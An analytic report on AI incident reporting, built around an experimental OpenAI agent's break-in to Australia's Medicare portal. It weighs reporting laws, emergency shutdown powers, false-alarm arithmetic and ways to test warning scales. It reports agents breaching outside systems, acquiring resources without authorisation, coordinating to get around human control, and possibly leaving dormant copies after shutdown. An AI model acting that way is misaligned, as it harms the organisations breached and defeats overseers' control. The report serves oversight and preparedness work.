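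Two earlier decisions, had they been made differently, might have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI chose to give an experimental model internet access without its full safeguards. Services Australia ran a portal with a weakness that its own testers helped confirm within days of learning about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, which suggests that a routine security test might have found the same flaw. Neither decision clearly passes the information test, because each party would have had to look for a problem it had no specific reason to suspect.

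At the hearing, Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and looked for technical contacts.

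Waiting for a fuller picture did not produce an accurate one. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the OpenAI statement of 28 September that IT-Online quotes, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or the two texts may use "credentials" differently. Defenders need to know quickly whether credentials were taken, because stolen passwords need changing at once. A company can send a short notice on the first day and correct it later, as long as the recipient knows it may change.

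Services Australia also lost time. It checked the inbox once a day and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Ministers missed another opportunity earlier in September, when Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles had the authority to demand answers but did not know there was anything to ask about.

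OpenAI now says it notifies affected organisations immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that it is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and that by the hearing it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Kwon told the committee that the company monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. He said this let the company warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and the company supplied the figure.

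### What the law requires developers to report

A legal deadline could have shortened the 29 days between discovery and warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the reporting rules of several jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds specific deadlines. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

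| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | A breach must have, but not injury or damage beyond it |
| EU code | A death | 10 days | Yes |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |
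| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days | For three of the four kinds |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Not the threatened injury |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: death or injury from a loss of control, death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the only trigger in the table that clearly covers what the OECD calls an AI hazard, an event that could lead to harm but has not.

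The 24-hour rule provides a limited chance to stop the escalation because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an agent gained control of a hospital's equipment but had not yet hurt anyone, the rule would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

Zhang and colleagues write that New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

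None of these rules clearly covered the Medicare incident. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU's rules concern models that companies offer on the European market, but this model was internal and the portal was Australian. Australia had no such rule. The agent broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

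Even a suitable rule would have had a limited effect, because these deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident. A five-day deadline counted from 12 August would have produced a warning by 17 August, still more than eight weeks after the break-in. Faster detection would have saved more time. A strict deadline can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, since it has nothing to report until it finds one. Lawmakers have tried to reduce the drawbacks of reporting. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

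Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident on 10 November. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. Misaligned behaviour can occur without causing harm, so such a rule would cover more than most of the triggers in the table. The recommendations do not themselves create a duty or set a starting date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. Officials will also consider creating an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, though some headlines reported this as already decided.

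### Emergency powers

A government that learns of an incident from a report still needs a way to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (July 2025), identifies gaps that correspond closely to the four tests.

Governments lacked information because there was no agreement on which capabilities or warning signs matter. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. No clear threshold determined when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials could not be sure when they had the authority to act. The study warned that firewalls and similar defences may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The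 study recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and consideration of mandatory reporting.

Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of response. Circuit-breakers are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. They suit accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, because separating the systems stops the problem. Escalatory measures suit a system that actively resists control. People authorise each step, at higher levels of government as the steps get more drastic, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone:

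| Severity | Circuit-breakers | Escalatory measures |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic off switches; limits on how fast a system may act; points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators; dividing national networks into sections | Cutting networks; denying computing power; a coordinated international response |
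| Class 2 | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutting down power and production |

The Class 1 measures would need new legal powers in many countries. Gruetzemacher suggests that regulators should be able to order the shutdown of AI systems in every sector and control who may use computing power in an emergency. A circuit-breaker should also fail safe, so that disabling it disconnects the systems.

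Responders still have work to do after stopping a system, because a hostile one may have left dormant copies that start again when people restore the network. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containing the threat from neutralising it and wants systems to restart in a restricted diagnostic mode. There is little evidence on how well any of this would work, because nobody has yet had to contain such a system.

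China has gone further than most countries in adding AI to its existing emergency arrangements. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines issued that September define four levels of severity for incidents involving generative AI. The guidelines cover prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues think prevention remains underdeveloped. They recommend that developers commit in advance to particular safeguards that they would apply once a model passes a dangerous level of capability. That would settle part of the authority test before an emergency, because nobody would have to argue during one about whether to act.

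### False alarms and delay

Every party in this sequence can also act too soon. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, F the cost of acting on a false one, and D the extra harm caused by waiting if it is real. Acting at once is better on average when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

p > F ÷ (F + D)

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and ten of them are doing something seriously wrong. Its monitor catches 65 per cent of those ten, the best result on the harder tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. The monitor will raise about 106 alarms, of which six or seven are real, so p, the share of alarms that are real, is about 6 per cent.

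Pausing one flagged agent for a check might cost $200 if the alarm is false, while leaving a dangerous one running might cost $50,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above 0.4 per cent, so the company should pause every agent that the monitor flags. Halting the whole programme might cost $1 million if the alarm is false, while delaying a necessary halt might cause $5 million of harm. That raises the threshold to about 17 per cent. A single alarm does not make real danger that likely, but several alarms pointing to the same problem might.

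These figures are invented, and D is hard to estimate in practice. The formula also leaves out what people learn by waiting. A short delay can be worthwhile if the harm grows slowly and an hour's investigation would settle the question. F is larger than it looks if staff stop reading alarms carefully after a hundred false ones.

The case for sending the Medicare warning early is clear. A mistaken notice would have taken up a few days of the security team's time at Services Australia and caused OpenAI some embarrassment. OpenAI could also have kept investigating after sending it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness after about ten hours, compared with two and a half years in the past, according to HeadTopics. His figure does not apply directly to a flaw that perhaps only OpenAI knew about, but it suggests how much harm a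 month's silence could allow if somebody else found the flaw.

The calculation is hardest for the most drastic measures. Shutting down power and production would disrupt food, water and medical care for perhaps billions of people, so F, the harm from a false alarm, would itself be catastrophic. If a false alarm would do half as much damage as a real loss of control left to continue, officials should act only when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds one in three. Gruetzemacher therefore asks for very high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown and thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for it, but concedes that officials may not reach that confidence quickly.

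Good reserves of food, medicine and power would lower this threshold. If they cut the damage from a shutdown to a tenth of the damage from the loss of control, the threshold would fall from 33 to about 9 per cent.

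## Testing scenario analyses against past incidents

Officials weighing the risk of a false alarm against the risk of delay need to know how likely the danger is to be real. They estimate this using a method such as a warning scale, a list of reporting criteria or a scenario, and the method may be wrong. Analysts have no severe losses of control to test it on, but they can test it on the smaller incidents on record.

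### Fit, retrodiction and prediction

Analysts can check a method in three ways, which differ greatly in difficulty. A method fits if it gives the right answers for the cases its designers built it from. It retrodicts if it gives the right answers for other past cases, using only what people knew at the time. It predicts if it gives the right answers for future events, and the analyst writes those answers down before the events happen.

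Comparing incidents suggested, for example, that an unauthorised act is most likely to cause serious harm when nobody can refuse it beforehand or reverse it afterwards. This rule fits the erased drive and the malicious code that a maintainer refused, but that was almost guaranteed because the rule was based on those cases.

The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal is a better test because it wasn't used to form the rule. By 12 August OpenAI knew that its model had entered the portal and copied internal files. The rule predicts serious harm because nobody had a chance to refuse this and the copying can't be undone. No serious harm has come to light so far, so the rule seems to have given a false alarm, probably because it doesn't account for what the files contained.

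Retrodiction also requires the analyst to ignore what she has learned since the incident. When Grigorev's course platform disappeared at about 11 p.m., he could find no backup, so anyone applying the rule then would have predicted a permanent loss. Amazon's staff found a copy an hour and a half later. An analyst who now calls the deletion reversible, and so counts the case as a success for the rule, is using a fact that Grigorev didn't have.

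A method can also fit past incidents by accident. Eight yes-or-no questions have 256 possible sets of answers, so a designer who chooses which sets count as serious after seeing the incidents can classify almost any ten correctly. Testing the method on future incidents rules this out, but the method may be out of date before enough of them have happened to judge it.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

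Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, attempted something close to retrodiction. They wanted to know whether reporting criteria detect the incidents that lawmakers wrote them for, which they say nobody had tested on real AI incidents. They collected 27 candidate dimensions from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor works through these in order:

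1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military use, put it out of scope?
3. Did AI help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
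5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means the incident requires international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means only that no international response is necessary. An incident escalates if severe harm spreads across borders, or if the incident meets the third criterion, even if nobody has suffered harm yet.

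Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents to cover the main risks in the EU's code of practice and some newer ones. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered an escalation, at which point, and on what evidence:

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
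| Thousands of people use the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent | Escalate | Combined severity |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Combined severity |
| An agent publicly attacks the matplotlib maintainer | Alert | Below the threshold for escalation |
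| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's involvement unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exemption |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report violent conversations with a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence runs influence campaigns with AI-written news | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and irreversibility |
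| A linked network of websites feeds disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | The same |

Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. The criteria worked best on severe events with a clear beginning and a traceable AI cause, such as the hacking campaign. Gomez and colleagues also varied the facts of each incident, such as the number of countries affected or the data that developers made available, to see when the result would change. They do not list the result of each variant.

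The attack on the matplotlib maintainer is the only one of the ten incidents that they class as a loss of control. It led only to an alert, although loss of developer control is one of the triggers for immediate escalation. Whether an alert was the right response depends on how loss of control is defined. There is a case for immediate escalation under the Institute for Security and Technology's short definition, which requires only that a system leave its authorised constraints. There is no such case under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because nobody had trouble regaining control.

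### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues use this exercise and a reading of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 to identify four design patterns that they expect will cause reporting rules to miss incidents.

Gomez and colleagues want reporting to start before any harm occurs when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. For example, a developer may see that its model has given someone help with a weapon but not what that person does next, while the people who could observe the harm don't know about the conversation. International health rules already work this way for smallpox, since a country must report a case whether or not the disease has spread.

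Rules that assess each incident alone can also miss harm that accumulates. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 for severity, but millions of them together do much more damage. The EU's digital resilience rules require financial firms to combine related failures that share a root cause.

Some legal thresholds are impractical to test. The AI Act counts certain breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but a developer would first have to identify every relevant obligation and the data that would reveal a breach. According to Gomez and colleagues, SB 53 has the opposite problem. Its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, are clear, but they exclude a security breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU's financial rules fall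 between the two, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

The last pattern is looking for separate incidents when the harm is continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no clear start or end, so a rule based on incidents will either never trigger or stay triggered permanently. Banks agree on a normal rate of fraud and respond when losses rise well above it, and Gomez and colleagues suggest doing the same here. Companies would have to define the harms consistently and measure them continuously, which they don't yet do. A gradual loss of control would be hard to report for the same reason.

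These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mainly from reading the laws. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to the ten incidents but did not report applying SB 53 or the AI Act to the same cases. That comparison would have shown directly which incidents the laws miss.

### Why the result is hard to score

The choice of cases limits what the ten results can prove. Gomez and colleagues picked some of them to test particular criteria. For example, they included the ricin plot to see how the criteria apply to a near miss when nobody knows whether AI played a part. Choosing cases this way is good for finding gaps, but it means that "seven out of ten" is not a detection rate. The two Russian cases also overlap, since Gomez and colleagues cite the same AI Incident Database entry for both.

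More importantly, the sample is of almost no use for assessing false alarms. The three discarded incidents seem to have been ruled out by the first two criteria, because AI was not a confirmed cause or an exemption applied. The other seven all led to an escalation or an alert, so an assessor who flagged every in-scope incident that AI had caused would have picked out the same seven. The test would have needed some trivial incidents to show that the later criteria can recognise them.

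There is also no agreed right answer to compare the results with. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale includes no method for combining them. Gomez and colleagues still list both as escalations because of the combined harm, which they note regulators had clearly treated as severe. Strictly applied, the criteria would have produced only an alert in both cases, leaving three escalations and four alerts. The stricter result might be worse policy, but without a right answer fixed in advance, no one can tell whether the criteria failed or the assessors corrected them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

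### The warning levels after six months

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) warning levels in February 2026, before anyone knew about the summer's incidents, so they cannot have designed the levels to fit those incidents. On 6 August, IST applied the levels to the intrusion into Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches and AISI's hacking test, and placed all of them at Level 2.

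IST's two reasons are that the agents' behaviour had moved from test environments to real systems, and that all the incidents showed the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It adds that the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task, or to appear to finish it, rather than pursuing any broader goal.

IST's description of the incidents would support a higher level. IST finds two indicators in the Hugging Face intrusion, which meets one of the criteria for Level 3, and three in AISI's test, which meets one for Level 4. It might also have counted manipulation as a third indicator in the Hugging Face intrusion, because the February definition includes coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control, and OpenAI had disclosed on 5 August that its agents had worked together. IST instead lists this collaboration as an open question. A sceptic could argue for Level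 1, because every incident began in a test and researchers had deliberately switched off some safeguards in most of them. If the same events can justify any level from 1 to 4, it is hard to see what could have shown the levels to be wrong.

A rating is informative if different events would have led to a different rating. Level 2 does poorly by this standard. By the reasoning IST applied in August, the deletion of Replit's live database in 2025 would already have justified Level 2. The level stayed the same even though hundreds of agents have since broken into a company's servers and AISI has described its own case as the first clear real-world appearance of risks from autonomy and deception without specific prompting.

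IST's rating is more useful for countering two cruder views: that such behaviour occurs only in laboratories, and that the incidents were a catastrophe. IST complains that most earlier analysis was either very alarmist or far too dismissive. But a reader could learn as much from a plain statement that agents had breached real systems and people had stopped them.

IST called its August analysis *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. IST deserves some credit for foresight, because the February report's definition of unauthorised resource acquisition includes gaining higher permissions and getting into restricted systems, and agents did both in July. However, the definition was based on behaviour that researchers had already seen, and the report gave no probability or date for anything the definition listed. A real prediction would have given, for example, a probability that agents would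 breach at least one outside organisation by September.

The most testable part of the August analysis is its account of what caused the incidents. IST finds that three conditions were present in every incident: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. This is a hypothesis about which precautions matter, but it rests only on runs that went wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, which involved six of the runs. If most of the other 141,000 runs had the same three conditions, the conditions cannot explain why those six ended differently, although removing one of them might still have prevented the breaches.

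### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measure, it compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The Project judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
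|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85 per cent by mid-2025, up from 72 | 74.5 per cent |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| The leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent. The result for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was 66 per cent using a graph the authors had published with an error in it, or 104 per cent using a central projection from their model.

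In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the estimated pace to roughly 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the change may come from the new list rather than from faster progress. They judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 less accurate because it described China's government merging its companies' AI projects, which had apparently not happened.

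By November the assessment had changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cited an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. METR would not have found any figure from 1.3 to 3 times surprising. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, on this measure, the world was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that below 50 per cent.

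The speed-up that AI gives to AI research is the most important measure in the scenario, because it drives everything that happens after 2026. Until August it was among the measures furthest behind. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said the measure scored only 17 per cent mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point. It went from far behind to five months ahead within a year, largely because of new estimates of the same quantity, so it is still too uncertain to confirm much. If METR's estimate holds up, though, it is better evidence for the middle of the scenario than any coding score.

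People who grade their own predictions may be biased, but this group published its misses, and some outsiders broadly agree with its assessment. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the original model and expected slower progress, but a year later FutureSearch found that many specific predictions looked close to reality.

Even if all the scenario's predictions about the pace of AI progress proved correct, that would not confirm the later steps, in which the company's AI system works against its makers. Those steps depend on what goals the systems acquire and whether people notice in time. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that claims about capabilities can be graded rigorously, but a claim that a model was aligned can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

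Evidence favours one view over another only if the two views predicted different things. Suppose one analyst thinks a very capable AI system has an 80 per cent chance of hiding a dangerous goal from its developers, and another thinks the chance is 10 per cent. If both expected AI to advance at the pace we have seen, that pace gives neither of them a reason to change her estimate. Real forecasters disagree in a similar way. As Epoch AI explains in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, someone who considers benchmarks a poor guide to human-level AI can expect it later than others do without expecting slower progress on benchmarks.

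### Long paths and known endings

Confirming the early steps of a scenario does make the whole path more likely, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a path has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole path is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Once the first two steps have occurred, three remain, and the chance rises to 0.8³, or 51 per cent. The last three steps are as uncertain as before, so an analyst who raises her estimate much further needs a reason to think that the early steps make the later ones more likely than she had assumed.

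Each step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. This is the conjunction problem, which Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters overlooked. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says it is valuable to work through a specific possibility in detail even if it is unlikely.

Small errors in the estimates for individual steps also compound. If each of the five steps had a 90 per cent chance, the whole path would have a 59 per cent chance, but at 70 per cent each it would have only a 17 per cent chance. Even if one path is unlikely, the harm may not be, because other paths may lead to it. If an agent could destroy a hospital's records in five independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A test based only on whether events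 followed the predicted path will therefore count some useful warnings as failures.

Knowing how a case ended creates the opposite error, called hindsight bias. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one in three chance, while those told that the British had won gave it well over half. People still favoured the outcome they had been told when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

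An analyst who reviews a disaster may feel that five steps were each 95 per cent certain when each had only an 80 per cent chance. She would then put the chance of the whole path at 77 per cent instead of 33. She will probably judge the people involved too harshly for not foreseeing the disaster. She will probably also overrate her own method, because a method that "would have predicted" the disaster only had to match what now looks obvious. The assessors in Gomez and colleagues' study and the analysts at IST all knew how their cases had turned out.

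### A test that a method could fail

A better test would hide the endings. It could work as follows:

1. The designers publish their criteria and then stop changing them.
2. Someone who had no part in the design prepares 60 case files from AI companies, testing bodies and incident databases. In 12 of them, serious harm followed. The other 48 include near misses, alerts that came to nothing and ordinary runs.
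3. Before anyone sees the files, the organisers define serious harm, for example as a loss to someone outside the operator's organisation that nobody reversed within 30 days.
4. Each file stops at a fixed moment, such as one hour after the first alert, and contains only what people knew then.
5. Five raters assess each file separately. For each one they record a level or a decision and the chance, in per cent, that serious harm will follow.
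6. A second group of raters does the same without the method.
7. Both groups then repeat the exercise every month with new incidents whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

For the July intrusion, a file might stop on 27 June. Raters would see an alert about a hacking test and an improvised message board, with no mention of Hugging Face. Many raters would recognise a famous case, so the organisers would have to change names and other details or, better still, use unpublished incidents.

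All raters should also work from the same incident file. IST's August analysis gives 17 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, while AISI's incident report gives 19. Raters who use different sources may seem to disagree about the method when they actually disagree about the facts.

Language models could do much of the rating cheaply. MIT publishes ratings of every incident in the AI Incident Database made by such a system. It reports that the system agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, though the supporting study has not yet been published. But a model's training data may include the outcome of the incident, so the organisers would need a model whose training ended before the incident.

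The second group of raters does not use the method, because experienced people may do just as well without it. Comparing the two groups can show whether the method makes raters more accurate or only makes them agree with each other more.

A common way to score the forecasts is the Brier score, the average of the squared differences between each forecast and what happened, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better. A rater who knew only that 12 of the 60 files ended in harm could give every file a 20 per cent chance and score 0.16. If the method flagged 21 files, 9 that ended in harm and 12 that did not, and its users gave the flagged files a 43 per cent chance and the rest 8 per cent, they would score 0.13, a modest improvement. A rater who gave every file a 100 per cent chance would miss no harmful cases but would score 0.80.

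Sixty files is still a small test. Finding 9 of the 12 harmful cases is consistent with a true detection rate from about 43 to 95 per cent. The monthly forecasts would gradually narrow that range, provided the designers had said beforehand what would count against the forecasts. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum post that grades a well-known essay of the same name two years on, is a good model. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

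The harmless files matter most when a company wants to use the method at scale. In the example, the method wrongly flagged 12 of the 48 harmless files, or a quarter. If it had the same error rates on Anthropic's 141,006 evaluation runs, it would flag about 35,000 of them, including four or five of the six that mattered.
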